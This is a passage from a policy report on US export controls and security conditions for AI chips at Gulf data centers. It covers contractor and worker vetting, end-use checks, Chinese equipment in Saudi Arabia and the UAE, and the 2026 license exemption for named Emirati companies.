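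No known US condition covers the Masdar project. The October 2024 rule applied to equipment entering the data center, the January 2025 guidelines were narrower, and the reported terms of Microsoft's license covered people and customers. The Straits Times reported that the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for chips and other US technology, but a solar farm would probably not count as an AI tie. An unpublished condition could go further, though banning Chinese equipment across the grid would be very expensive and would affect every household in Abu Dhabi.

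Saudi Arabia has made similar purchases. China's BYD supplied the Bisha battery, which can deliver 500 megawatts for four hours, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). The kingdom wants about 48 gigawatt-hours of grid storage by 2030. No public evidence shows that Bisha specifically serves a Humain site.

#### Cooling and control systems

Neither ALEC's reported statement nor the Microsoft announcement names the makers of the chillers, pumps, generators or switchgear, so it is unclear whether any of this equipment is Chinese. Even equipment from a non-Chinese brand could contain Chinese parts.

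The controllers deserve more attention than the metal parts. A building-management system reads temperatures and controls the pumps and chillers, often using BACnet or Modbus, two long-established protocols for industrial equipment. The older versions of both don't verify who sent a command, so anyone who gets onto the control network can switch off a pump.

A stopped cooling pump quickly becomes a problem. A rack of 72 GB300 processors draws up to 140 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. If its cooling loop held 200 liters of water and none of the heat escaped, the water would warm by about 10 degrees Celsius a minute. The servers would slow down or switch themselves off, probably before serious damage.

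A license could deal with this risk without banning every Chinese part. It could require the operator to list each device that accepts commands over a network, identify who can update its software, and close remote maintenance accounts when nobody is using them. The July 2026 rule instead lets approved US companies receive American items such as thermal imaging cameras for data-center construction without individual licenses, according to the Federal Register, but does not require them to choose American equipment.

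Chinese and American companies may also share a building. CSIS cited reports that Microsoft, Dell and Huawei had signed up as customers of a solar-powered data center in Dubai run by Moro Hub. Even if their servers are in separate rooms, these customers may depend on the same maintenance crews.

### Why ownership is hard to check

A US official who wants to know who owns a small cabling company working on the Abu Dhabi campus would first need to find the right registry. Each emirate licenses companies on its territory, and dozens of free zones, which offer foreign investors special rules, also register companies. In 2020 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, counted 39 company registries in the UAE.

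A registry search would usually confirm the company's name, license and legal status. Shareholder information varies by registry, and the financial free zones in Abu Dhabi and Dubai publish more than most. UAE law requires most companies to tell their registrar about anyone who ultimately owns or controls at least 25 percent. The authorities can see these filings, but the public can't. The Financial Action Task Force removed the UAE from its list of countries under closer monitoring in February 2024, partly because the country had improved this system.

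Even a complete filing can omit an important relationship. Five investors with 20 percent each would all fall below the ownership threshold. A company could also be entirely Emirati-owned but depend on a Chinese supplier for credit, equipment and trained staff, which a shareholder register would not show.

Larger contractors are easier to check because several are listed on a stock exchange. El Chmouri and Sazonov could report that the brothers Ibrahim and Khalid Al Moammar own just over 50 percent of MIS. ALEC's link to the Dubai government is equally clear. But knowing who owns either company does not help an investigator check the firms it hires.

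A contractor's conduct on past jobs is even harder to establish. A trade license lists the activities a company may carry out, but not whether a former client caught its staff copying plans. Clients often settle such disputes privately, and a company with a bad reputation can close and reopen under a new name. An investigator would need to get references from earlier clients and check where the managers worked before.

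US investigators have no authority in the UAE to search an office or make a contractor hand over its payroll, so they depend on the company's cooperation or on help from the Emirati authorities. But the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, and the Dubai government's investment arm controls ALEC. If US officials suspected a problem at Stargate UAE, they might have to ask the UAE to investigate companies that its own leaders run.

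State ownership also has some benefits. A government that owns a builder can get its records quickly, and the UAE has a strong interest in protecting its access to chips, so it will probably cooperate in most cases. Its cooperation is least reliable when the findings would embarrass a senior official or threaten a large project, because the UAE might then gain more by keeping quiet.

### What end-use checks can cover

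BIS conducts two main kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, an official visits or investigates the proposed recipient before BIS decides on an application. In a post-shipment verification, an official checks whether the goods have arrived and whether the recipient is using them as promised. The export control officer in the UAE can do both and can build relationships with local customs officials that a visitor from Washington would not have.

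These checks suit chips well because chips have serial numbers and a stated destination. Suppose G42 installs its 35,000 processors in 487 racks, and 24 of the racks are missing or contain the wrong hardware. An inspector who picks 60 racks at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. At ten minutes per rack, the inspection takes ten hours.

The same visit would be unlikely to uncover a hidden device. If an installer had put one behind a single rack, a sample of 60 of the 487 racks would have a 12 percent chance of including that rack. The inspector would also have to recognize the device, which might look like an ordinary cable connector. If it were inside a wall or under the floor, checking every rack would not reveal it.

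BIS also needs the host government to allow its visits. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to the company harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. The policy gives the UAE a good reason to admit inspectors, but four months is enough time to remove evidence from a building.

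Construction contractors are mostly outside this system because they are neither consignees nor end users. BIS mentions them once in the July 2026 rule, to explain that its approval of UAE government agencies does not extend to the agencies' contractors or to government-owned corporations. Government ownership alone therefore doesn't allow a builder to receive chips without a license, though a state-owned builder can still build a hall for another company's chips without appearing in any export paperwork.

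If BIS wanted its officer to check builders, it could require the license applicant to name every company working on cabling, cooling controls and security systems, keep those companies' staff lists, and give BIS access to the lists. The officer would still need help from people who know how to inspect a building, because finding a concealed cable takes different skills from tracing diverted goods.

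### Who does the work

Migrants make up more than 95 percent of the workforce in Gulf construction and domestic work, according to the International Labour Organization (ILO). Most construction workers come from South Asia, mainly India, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Nepal. Many in Saudi Arabia also come from Egypt. Saudi Arabia's 2022 census counted 13.4 million foreign residents, about 42 percent of the population. They included 2.1 million Bangladeshis and around 1.9 million Indians.

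An American company can't avoid the problem by asking for local staff, because neither country has nearly enough citizens in the building trades. Bringing thousands of electricians from the United States would be slow and extremely expensive. CSIS found that Emirati officials considered their ability to build quickly an advantage over the United States. One told CSIS that the UAE was part of the world that "still remembers how to build." That speed depends on recruiting large crews from abroad at short notice.

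Even workers with no access to computers learn things about a site, and nobody can keep a large project's location secret from them. The location of Stargate UAE, near Al Dhafra Air Base outside Abu Dhabi, was not publicly known until Iran's armed forces issued a video in April 2026 with a map purporting to show it. The Straits Times reported that two people familiar with the matter had confirmed the location. By then, thousands of workers had been traveling there for months. Nothing suggests that any of them told Iran, which could also have used satellite images.

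### One electrician's papers

If a labor-supply company in Abu Dhabi wanted to hire an electrician from Nepal and send him to a cabling contractor at a new data center, he would collect most of the following documents before he reached the site.

| Document | Issuer | What it proves | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship certificate | District office in Nepal | Nepal recognizes him as a citizen | A local official may have relied on false family papers |
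| Passport | Nepal's Department of Passports | His face matches the photograph issued under that name | A genuine passport can rest on a false certificate |
| Police report | Nepal Police | They found no criminal record under his name | It does not cover jobs in other countries |
| Skill certificate | Nepal's National Skill Testing Board | Someone using his name passed a trade test | Another person may have taken the test, or the paper may be forged |
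| Labor approval | Nepal's Department of Foreign Employment | Nepal approved a particular job abroad | It protects workers and is not a security check |
| Work permit | UAE labor ministry | A named company may employ him | The company may send him to work for another firm |
| Residence permit and Emirates ID | UAE federal identity authority | His fingerprints match the person it registered | It cannot prove that his earlier history is true |
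| Site pass | Site operator or main contractor | He may enter certain areas | He may lend it to someone else or keep it after changing jobs |

The UAE began requiring foreign workers to provide a police report, called a certificate of good conduct, in February 2018 but suspended the requirement that April. A data-center operator can still ask for one. If Tamang had spent six years working in Qatar and Malaysia, the operator would also need reports from those countries, because a report from Nepal would cover little of his adult life.

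Even when everyone is honest, a computer comparing Ram Bahadur Tamang's papers with a watchlist might confuse him with another Ram Tamang or fail to link two of his own records. Tamang is both a surname and the name of a large ethnic group, and Bahadur is an extremely common middle name. Nepali certificates also use the Bikram Sambat calendar, which runs about 57 years ahead of the Western one, so a clerk can make a mistake when converting his date of birth.

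Labor-supply companies can also send substitutes for workers who have been checked. A contractor may check Tamang's papers in March, and the labor-supply company may learn in May that he has taken another job. If the crew is due the next morning, the company has a strong incentive to send his cousin with the same badge. Fingerprint readers at the gate would stop this if the operator had enrolled Tamang in person. A guard comparing hundreds of workers with small badge photographs at six in the morning might not notice the switch.

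The most serious gap is information that ordinary employers cannot see. If an intelligence service has recruited Tamang, his passport and police record will probably be clean. Indian, Nepali or American agencies might know something about him, but they do not share their files with a cabling contractor in Abu Dhabi. The UAE can search its own security records and could ask the US government to check names, though the two governments have not described any such arrangement.

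Contractors' staff at Abu Dhabi's oil and gas facilities already need passes from the state authority that protects critical infrastructure. The AI campus may use the same system or a stricter one, alongside the personnel screening in G42's Regulated Technology Environment.

### A nationality bar compared with individual vetting

A guard can enforce a nationality bar like the one Semafor's sources described at G42's sites quickly and at little cost by reading passports. US officials also have a reason to treat Chinese citizens differently, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A worker with family in China may find it very hard to refuse a request from the authorities there.

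The nationality bar excludes few people on a site where most workers are South Asian. It is therefore easy for contractors to accept, but nearly everyone still needs another kind of check. An intelligence service that knows about the rule can pay someone with an Indian or Nepali passport, or approach a European engineer who visits twice a year to service the cooling controls. That engineer probably has much better access than a Chinese laborer would.

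Citizenship can also change. CSIS noted that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up US citizenship for Emirati citizenship. The EAR's test for releasing controlled technology to a foreign person is based on that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. This test is simple to apply, but it does not account for where the person lived before or whom they worked for.

The January 2025 guidelines would have required individual vetting. For a senior network engineer with a traceable career, investigators could call former employers and check for money problems or unexplained travel, which would probably reveal much more than nationality. For a laborer with a series of short jobs and employers that no longer exist, vetting might reveal almost nothing.

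Vetting a large workforce also produces mistakes. If a name check wrongly flagged 2 percent of 5,000 workers, officials would have to review 100 innocent people, and turnover would add more cases every month. The check would still miss a recruited worker with a clean record. Detailed vetting therefore makes most sense for the smaller group who handle network cables, cameras, door locks and control systems. For a concrete crew that never enters a finished hall, confirming identity and employer may be enough.

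Barring particular employers may be more useful than either approach for some risks, since excluding a Chinese state contractor removes more opportunities for interference than excluding one of its electricians. The operator then has to enforce the rule at every level of subcontracting, where it is again difficult to find out who owns each company.

### Workers' rights and discrimination

Barring workers by nationality denies them jobs because of something they did not choose and may be unable to change. The UAE's 2021 labor law prohibits discrimination based on national origin. Both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have ratified the ILO's main convention against discrimination at work, which covers "national extraction," meaning a person's birthplace, ancestry or foreign origin. Current citizenship is not quite the same as national extraction, but a rule against Chinese passport holders comes close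 to discriminating on that basis. Rejecting people for having Chinese parents would clearly go further, because it would discriminate by ancestry.

Supporters of a ban can reply that states commonly restrict access to sensitive places by citizenship. The ILO convention also has a security exception, but it covers individuals justifiably suspected of activities against the state and gives them a right of appeal. That exception fits individual vetting much better than a rule covering 1.4 billion people.

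The US government has penalized companies for applying export rules too broadly in the United States. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks discriminated against non-US citizens. The case suggests that a company should identify which jobs involve controlled technology before excluding people from all of them, though it does not set the rules for a building site in Abu Dhabi.

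Individual vetting can also harm workers. A migrant's right to live in the Gulf often depends on a job, and many borrow to pay recruiters' fees, even where such fees are illegal. A worker who fails a secret check could lose his income and residence permit while still owing a year's wages at home. If an agency charges workers for the extra certificates, vetting would add to their debt before they arrive.

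This is also a security problem, because a worker in debt is easier to bribe and one whose employer holds his passport is easier to threaten. Employers would reduce both risks by paying recruitment costs and letting workers keep their passports. An operator could require both in its contracts and interview workers without their supervisors present. It could also move a worker with an unresolved check to less sensitive work at the same pay, rather than dismissing him.

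Some objections to screening concern personal data. An operator that screens a crew thoroughly might collect family details, financial records and phone contacts, then share them with Emirati or US security services. A worker who needs the job cannot freely refuse. Operators could ask for this information only from people entering the most sensitive rooms and delete it after they leave. Those workers would still have to trust a security service they can't challenge in practice, which is a good reason to use measures that need less personal information.

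### Protecting a site without trusting every worker

There appears to be no publicly documented case of builders compromising a Gulf AI data center. This is only mildly reassuring, because the large sites are new, operators have no general duty to announce a compromise they find, and a well-hidden device may go unnoticed for years. Cases elsewhere show the risk is real.

In 1985 American officials stopped work on a new US embassy in Moscow because Soviet builders had filled the structure with listening devices. Many were inside concrete sections cast off-site, where Americans could not watch the work. The United States eventually removed the top two floors and brought in American crews to build four secure ones. A data center that uses prefabricated walls or power units has a similar weakness, so inspections should begin at the factory.

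A Chinese state company built the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia. In January 2018 Le Monde reported that computers there had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years, and that technicians had found microphones in the walls and desks. The Chinese government and the chairman of the African Union's commission rejected the report.

A contractor can also let attackers in unintentionally. In 2013 hackers used login details stolen from a refrigeration company to enter the network of the US retailer Target and take data on about 40 million payment cards. Separating the company's account from Target's payment systems could have prevented the theft, but vetting its technicians would not have.

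**Escorts** work best when few workers need them. At one escort for every ten workers, a site with 5,000 people present would need 500 escorts, many of whom would spend the day watching routine work such as concreting. If only 300 people worked on cables and controls, 30 escorts could cover them. An escort needs enough technical knowledge to recognize an unexpected connection and the authority to stop the work.

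Separate zones reduce the number of people who need close supervision. On a campus that opens in stages, the operator can fence off the running halls from the building site and give each its own entrance. It also has to keep construction crews away from any cable ducts and cooling plants that the two areas share.

**Inspection before chips arrive** would take place when the United States has the most influence. Builders already use "hold points," stages at which they must stop until an inspector approves the work. An operator could add one before builders close each wall over network cables and another before the first servers enter the hall. The inspector would compare photographs, plans and equipment lists with what is on site. A US license could then require a signed report, from someone the contractor did not hire, before each shipment.

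**Tamper checks** continue after the builders leave. A technician can send a pulse of light down an optical fiber and measure the reflections, which show where the fiber has joins or sharp bends. Repeating the test later may expose a new tap, though a skilled intruder can keep the change in reflections very small. Numbered seals can show that someone has opened a cabinet, and software checks can show that a controller is running an unapproved program. Encrypting traffic between halls limits what a tap can reveal.

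Operators still need vetting with these measures in place, because escorts and inspectors also have access and could accept bribes. But the measures let an operator concentrate its best checks on a few hundred people instead of spreading weak ones across thousands. They also work even if the operator doesn't know a laborer's politics or family history.

The revised plans for Abu Dhabi would make some of these checks harder. Sources in the Straits Times report expect the later phases to be spread over several locations, with some facilities possibly underground. Each location would need its own gates, escorts and inspectors. Blast-resistant concrete would also make it much harder to open up a wall if an inspector later doubted what was behind it.

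## 2025 to 2026: Saudi Arabia and Humain

In November 2025 Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same approval as G42, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Humain had little old equipment to remove because it launched only in May 2025, on the eve of President Trump's visit to Riyadh, whereas G42 had filled its own server halls with Huawei hardware and then had to scrap it. Most of the Chinese technology in Saudi Arabia belongs to other companies, and the kingdom has made no public promise to remove it.

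### Chinese clouds in Riyadh and Saudi money in China

Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in September 2023, after saying it would invest $400 million over five years. A cloud region is a group of data centers that a provider runs as one service. Huawei intended this one to serve customers across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. Saudi mobile operators, including STC and Zain, have also built 5G networks with Huawei equipment.

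Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud group, entered the Saudi market through a joint venture, the Saudi Cloud Computing Company, which started in 2022 with two data centers in Riyadh. STC held 55 percent of the venture at launch, and Alibaba's cloud arm held 27 percent. Both Chinese companies still listed Riyadh among their cloud regions in 2025, and neither is known to have withdrawn since.

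STC also owns Center3, Humain's partner at one of its Riyadh sites. So STC works with Alibaba on one set of data centers and, through Center3, with Humain on another. No public evidence suggests that the two sets share equipment, but they could share fiber routes, maintenance firms or network staff, which a rule about what Humain buys would not cover.

In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, joined a funding round for the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025. Aramco had no stake in Humain then, but it has since acquired 49 percent, and the Public Investment Fund has kept 51 percent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The Zhipu investment gives BIS a reason to ask Humain about its owners' dealings as well as its own.

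The question of Chinese partners had come up earlier at Alat, a manufacturing company owned by the Public Investment Fund. Its chief executive, Amit Midha, told Bloomberg in May 2024 that the company would divest from China if the United States asked. He said that American requests so far had been to keep supply chains separate, which, as he described it, was a milder demand than the choice Washington had given G42. Alat nevertheless completed a $2 billion investment in the Chinese computer maker Lenovo in January 2025.

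### What Humain promised about Huawei

Humain made its clearest commitment three weeks before the chip approval. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he had given American officials detailed guarantees, including one that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). "In our case, I will never do that," he said.

The words "in our case" limit the promise to Humain. STC can keep its Huawei base stations and Huawei can keep its Riyadh cloud without Amin breaking his word. He also spoke of buying, which leaves some practical questions open:

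- A partner such as Center3 might buy the network equipment for a building that Humain uses.
- A contractor might supply cameras or cooling controls as part of a construction package.
- Another Chinese manufacturer, such as the camera maker Dahua, might replace Huawei as the supplier.

The guarantees Amin gave in private may cover all three. A careful license would cover them, because an American official worried about a switch cares where it is and who updates its software, regardless of which company paid for it.

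Removing Huawei nationwide would be a much larger project. Mobile operators would have to replace working 5G equipment across a country of more than 30 million people, and the government would have to close or buy out Huawei's cloud business. Washington did not get this from the UAE either, where e& still works with Huawei. A nationwide removal would also be excessive for most of the risks to a data center, since encryption and separate fiber routes can protect Humain's traffic at far lower cost.

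A ban on Huawei hardware does not cover Chinese software. Aramco's chief executive said in early 2025 that an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was making a big difference to Aramco's operations. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a Saudi company can run its models on its own machines without sending data to China.

### The AI partnership of November 2025

The United States and Saudi Arabia announced an AI agreement during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described a memorandum that gives the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence." "Foreign influence" could refer to Huawei switches, Chinese investors, Chinese cloud customers or all of these. Kelley, reporting for the technology news site Nextgov/FCW, asked for more details, but the White House said it had none.

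The next day the Saudi foreign minister and Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a *Joint Statement* (2025) on a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership," which may be another name for the same agreement. The statement covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, the building of AI infrastructure and investment in both countries. It presents Saudi Arabia's land, energy and location as advantages. It does not mention China, equipment suppliers, staff or the security of data centers.

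The published text for the UAE gave few details, but it referred to "robust US security standards" and called for a joint working group within 30 days. The Saudi statement contains neither and mentions security only once, in a general promise to deepen "shared security commitments."

The only official condition on the chips themselves is the security and reporting requirement that the US Commerce Department announced on the same day as the joint statement. The announcement covered Humain and G42 in a single sentence, so outsiders can't tell whether BIS set the same terms for both. Identical terms would be a little surprising, because BIS had been dealing with G42 for much longer.

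### What Humain is building

Humain's largest project with an American company is a 500-megawatt data center for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which Musk announced during the crown prince's visit. It was apparently still a plan a year later, when *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) said that Nvidia chips "will" power it. Neither company is known to have reported construction progress at a named site.

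Other projects are further along.

| Project | Planned size | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI data center | 500 megawatts | Announced, with no public report of construction |
| Humain campus at Oxagon, in Neom | 360 megawatts | Under construction, due to open in phases from late 2027 |
| Nvidia program | Up to 84 megawatts | Due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027 |
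| AMD and Cisco systems | Up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 | First systems running |
| Amazon's Saudi cloud region | Not given in megawatts | Due to open in 2026 |

These sizes can't simply be added together, because a chip program may occupy a building that another row already counts.

The first systems in use come from the chip company AMD. In late August 2026, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that machines with AMD's MI355X processors were live and serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond," according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain therefore already has customers who use the machines remotely from outside the country, and it has not published how it checks them. Exporting processors this powerful to Saudi Arabia requires a US license, so BIS presumably approved them, either under Humain's November allowance or separately.

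Oxagon also has a foreign customer, the Dutch cloud company Nebius, which signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). If Nebius rents the capacity to its own clients, Humain will be two contracts away from the people using the chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts in the Nvidia program are for an unnamed American customer. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) described Amazon's cloud region as ready to launch in 2026. That region is the simplest case for US officials, since an American company will deal with the customers directly.

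#### The money so far

In November 2026 Humain signed its first loans from the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund, worth up to $667 million. About $293 million is for processors, enough for roughly 25 megawatts of computing equipment. The other $373 million pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog.

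Based on the power figures used earlier for G42, Humain's 35,000 approved chips would need about 75 megawatts of computing capacity. The new grid connections could therefore support more than 13 times as many chips as the Commerce Department approved in November 2025. Humain is installing the electrical equipment long before BIS has decided on most of the chips. If BIS wants to influence who supplies that equipment, it would have to act now, through the licenses it has already granted.

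Humain's reported capacity targets have varied. In September, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) gave targets of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. In November, Arab News gave a target of 3 gigawatts by 2030. The figures may measure different things, but either 2030 target is ambitious, since the whole country had 467 megawatts of data-center capacity in early 2026, according to official Saudi data that Hancock cites.

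### The 600,000 chips

On the day of the November 2025 approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The approval covered about 6 percent of them. At the rate used for G42's chips, all 600,000 would need about 1.7 gigawatts, including cooling and electrical losses. Humain's plans included data centers in the United States, where chips need no export license, so the number it wants to bring into Saudi Arabia is probably lower.

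Hancock reports that in October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans to deploy around 27,000 processors in the kingdom. This is the best public guide to what will arrive soon. The approval is measured in GB300 equivalents, so 27,000 GB300s would fit within it. If Humain installs a newer and faster Nvidia model, each processor should count as more than one GB300, and 27,000 of them could exceed the limit.

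Neither Humain nor the Commerce Department has published how many chips have been delivered. The public record contains only an approval for 35,000 chips, a plan for 27,000 and an unstated number of AMD processors in use. An inspector in Riyadh would need the delivery records to know what to look for.

### Humain's safeguards compared with G42's

G42 has described its controls in outline, and outsiders have seen a few of them. Much less is known about Humain.

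| Matter | G42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei equipment | Says it scrapped Chinese hardware worth up to $2 billion | Says it will not buy any |
| Security framework | Regulated Technology Environment, operational according to the State Department | None announced |
| Tracking of chips and their use | Common operating picture, a pilot | None announced |
| Contract with a US partner on security | Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement with Microsoft, unpublished but partly described | None known |
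| Audits | Microsoft may audit use of its technology, and the UAE promised outside audits | None described in public |
| Ban on certain staff | Reported by anonymous sources | None reported |
| Outside observation | CSIS toured one site, and Microsoft says its staff watched equipment leave | No comparable account |
| Reporting to BIS | Required, details unpublished | Required, details unpublished |

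Humain's age explains some of the gap between it and G42. Humain is less than two years old, while G42's framework took shape only after years of negotiation. Humain also had no Huawei servers to remove, whereas Microsoft's engineers watched G42 remove its own. A new company can start with clean purchasing records, which are easier to audit than the removal of equipment from two dozen old data centers. An auditor could match every invoice since May 2025 to the equipment in the data halls.

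The missing contract is harder to explain by age. xAI's own contract with Humain may give it rights like Microsoft's, but neither xAI nor Humain has said so. Humain also invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, so xAI may be slow to report Humain, its landlord, to BIS.

BIS may have privately required everything in the G42 column from Humain. In *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati companies' compliance systems to shape what Washington asks of others in the region. Humain could probably save time by publishing its own framework before BIS asks for one.

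### Saudi Arabia's position under US export rules

Exporting advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia still requires a license. Squire Patton Boggs (2023) listed the kingdom among the countries that BIS brought under the requirement in October 2023 because they belonged to Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, the missile-technology group that the UAE left in July 2026. Hancock reports that, as of September, Saudi Arabia did not have the A:5 designation that the UAE had received.

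The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, did not change Saudi Arabia's status. It extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. For the existing D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, it formally reinstated the older requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

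The resulting license rules are inconsistent for American companies. The Reuters article *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that xAI and Amazon can bring chips into the UAE without a license. In Malaysia, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS described that exemption only for the five added countries, so xAI would still need a license for its chips in Saudi Arabia.

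#### The new limit on Chinese customers

The November rule also has a provision on remote use, which applies everywhere. An exporter needs a license, even for chips that stay in Riyadh, if it knows that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. One GB300 scores about 60,000 by Nvidia's published figures, so the threshold equals about 200 GB300s, or fewer than three full racks. A Chinese company could still rent a small amount of capacity from Humain, but not enough to train a leading model.

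Humain would have to apply the rule in a city where Huawei and Alibaba already sell cloud services. The rule would clearly cover selling capacity to Huawei's Riyadh subsidiary. Alibaba's joint venture, the Saudi Cloud Computing Company, is a harder case because a Saudi group held the majority at its launch. It might pass the headquarters test on ownership alone. But the rule also covers computing power supplied indirectly, or "for" a Chinese company, and calls for data centers to look into their customers' Chinese owners. If the joint venture used Humain's chips to run Alibaba's services, Humain would be unwise to proceed without a license.

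Data centers that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. BIS also warned that it may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion, which gives the Saudi government its own reason to monitor Riyadh's data centers, including those unconnected to Humain.

### Whether to treat Saudi Arabia like the UAE

Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf partners. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argued in January 2026 for a "plug-and-play" arrangement that the rest of the Gulf could join, reasoning that clear American standards would draw new buyers away from Chinese technology. Saudi Arabia has a Chinese alternative to American chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had been offering small numbers of its AI chips to buyers in the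 kingdom.

Some of the reasons BIS gave in the Federal Register for favoring the UAE also apply to Saudi Arabia. It signed a defense agreement with the United States in November 2025 and raised its promised investment there to almost $1 trillion. But the Saudi figure is a commitment, whereas BIS valued existing Emirati investment at over $1 trillion. BIS also praised the UAE as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade, and the Saudi announcements of November 2025 contain no similar assessment.

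The main argument for waiting to grant Humain a general exemption is that Washington would keep its leverage. At 35,000 chips per approval, Humain would need about 17 approvals to reach 600,000 chips. A general exemption would remove those checks before Humain has published a security framework or let outsiders describe a site. The UAE's exemption for G42 and Core42 is itself provisional, because the two companies must become American by April 2027 or apply again. Washington will therefore soon see how that condition works in practice.

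That condition would be hard for Humain to meet. Soliman told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors to prepare for a "G42-style arrangement." But its big new shareholder in 2026 was Aramco, which the Saudi state controls. Aramco and the Public Investment Fund together own all of Humain. Humain has proposed a $2.5 billion data-center fund for outside investors and a stock market listing by 2029, but neither would make it an American company.

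Congress may make any exemption harder to get. Hancock reports that after Jensen Huang left as head of Nvidia in November 2026, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, and John Moolenaar called for export controls in the annual defense act. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expected Nvidia itself to give more attention to end-use checks in the Gulf.

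BIS could take the smaller step of exempting only American companies in Saudi Arabia and requiring reports on each shipment, as it now does in Malaysia. xAI and Amazon would then be treated as they are in a neighboring country, while Humain would still need a license. But where Humain builds the hall and an American tenant brings the chips, the exemption would remove the license BIS could have used to set construction rules for Humain. BIS would need to make those rules a condition of the exemption, which it did not do for the five countries in its November summary.

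## July to December 2026: License-free chips for named companies in the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS exempted ten named companies and the UAE's government agencies from the license requirement for advanced AI chips. The exemption also took away BIS's main way of setting security conditions, which was to attach them to those licenses. The change came roughly five months into a war in which the UAE supported the United States and Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf.

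### War damage and construction delays

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, in a campaign Washington calls Operation Epic Fury. Data centers in Bahrain and the UAE were among the first targets of Iran's retaliation, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis in the American law and policy journal Just Security. When the analysis appeared on August 7, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Iranian missiles had hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again the week before, after a ceasefire collapsed.

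Iran also threatened Stargate UAE. Satellite images showed construction continuing there, but Just Security judged that the war had almost certainly slowed it. Air strikes disrupted ports, shipments arrived late and materials cost more. Just Security also expected skilled workers to be harder to recruit.

Two of the authors had modeled the economics of data centers. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months on average in the UAE and two years in the United States. They then assumed a six-month delay in the UAE, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5 percent of the capital invested. The delay alone would make connection four months slower in the UAE than in the United States. Under all three assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than an American one.

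The war also makes a site harder to check. If a ship carrying the planned cooling pumps can't dock, a contractor may buy others from whoever has them in stock, and the building would no longer match the equipment list that an inspector reviewed. After a missile strike, repair crews and spare parts enter a damaged hall in a hurry. No public report describes anyone exploiting such repairs in the Gulf, but an operator would be safer with vetted crews and spares ready before an attack.

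### How Emirati support shaped US policy

The UAE maintained its partnership with the United States during the fighting. When its first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips arrived in May, its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the country was "all in on American tech," according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026). Just Security wrote that by then, disputes within the Trump administration had stalled further chip exports, and Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated.

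The July rule settled much of that dispute in the UAE's favor. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for US security interests, including Operation Epic Fury. It added that the UAE had committed to preventing the diversion of US technology and had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

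TNW relays a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. Because of his two roles, he could raise both military cooperation and G42's chip supply with the same officials. The report does not establish that he traded one for the other.

BIS can learn very little from a government's wartime support about who wires a server hall in Abu Dhabi or who can log in to the cooling system, though that support may be a good reason to reward the government.

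### The approved recipients

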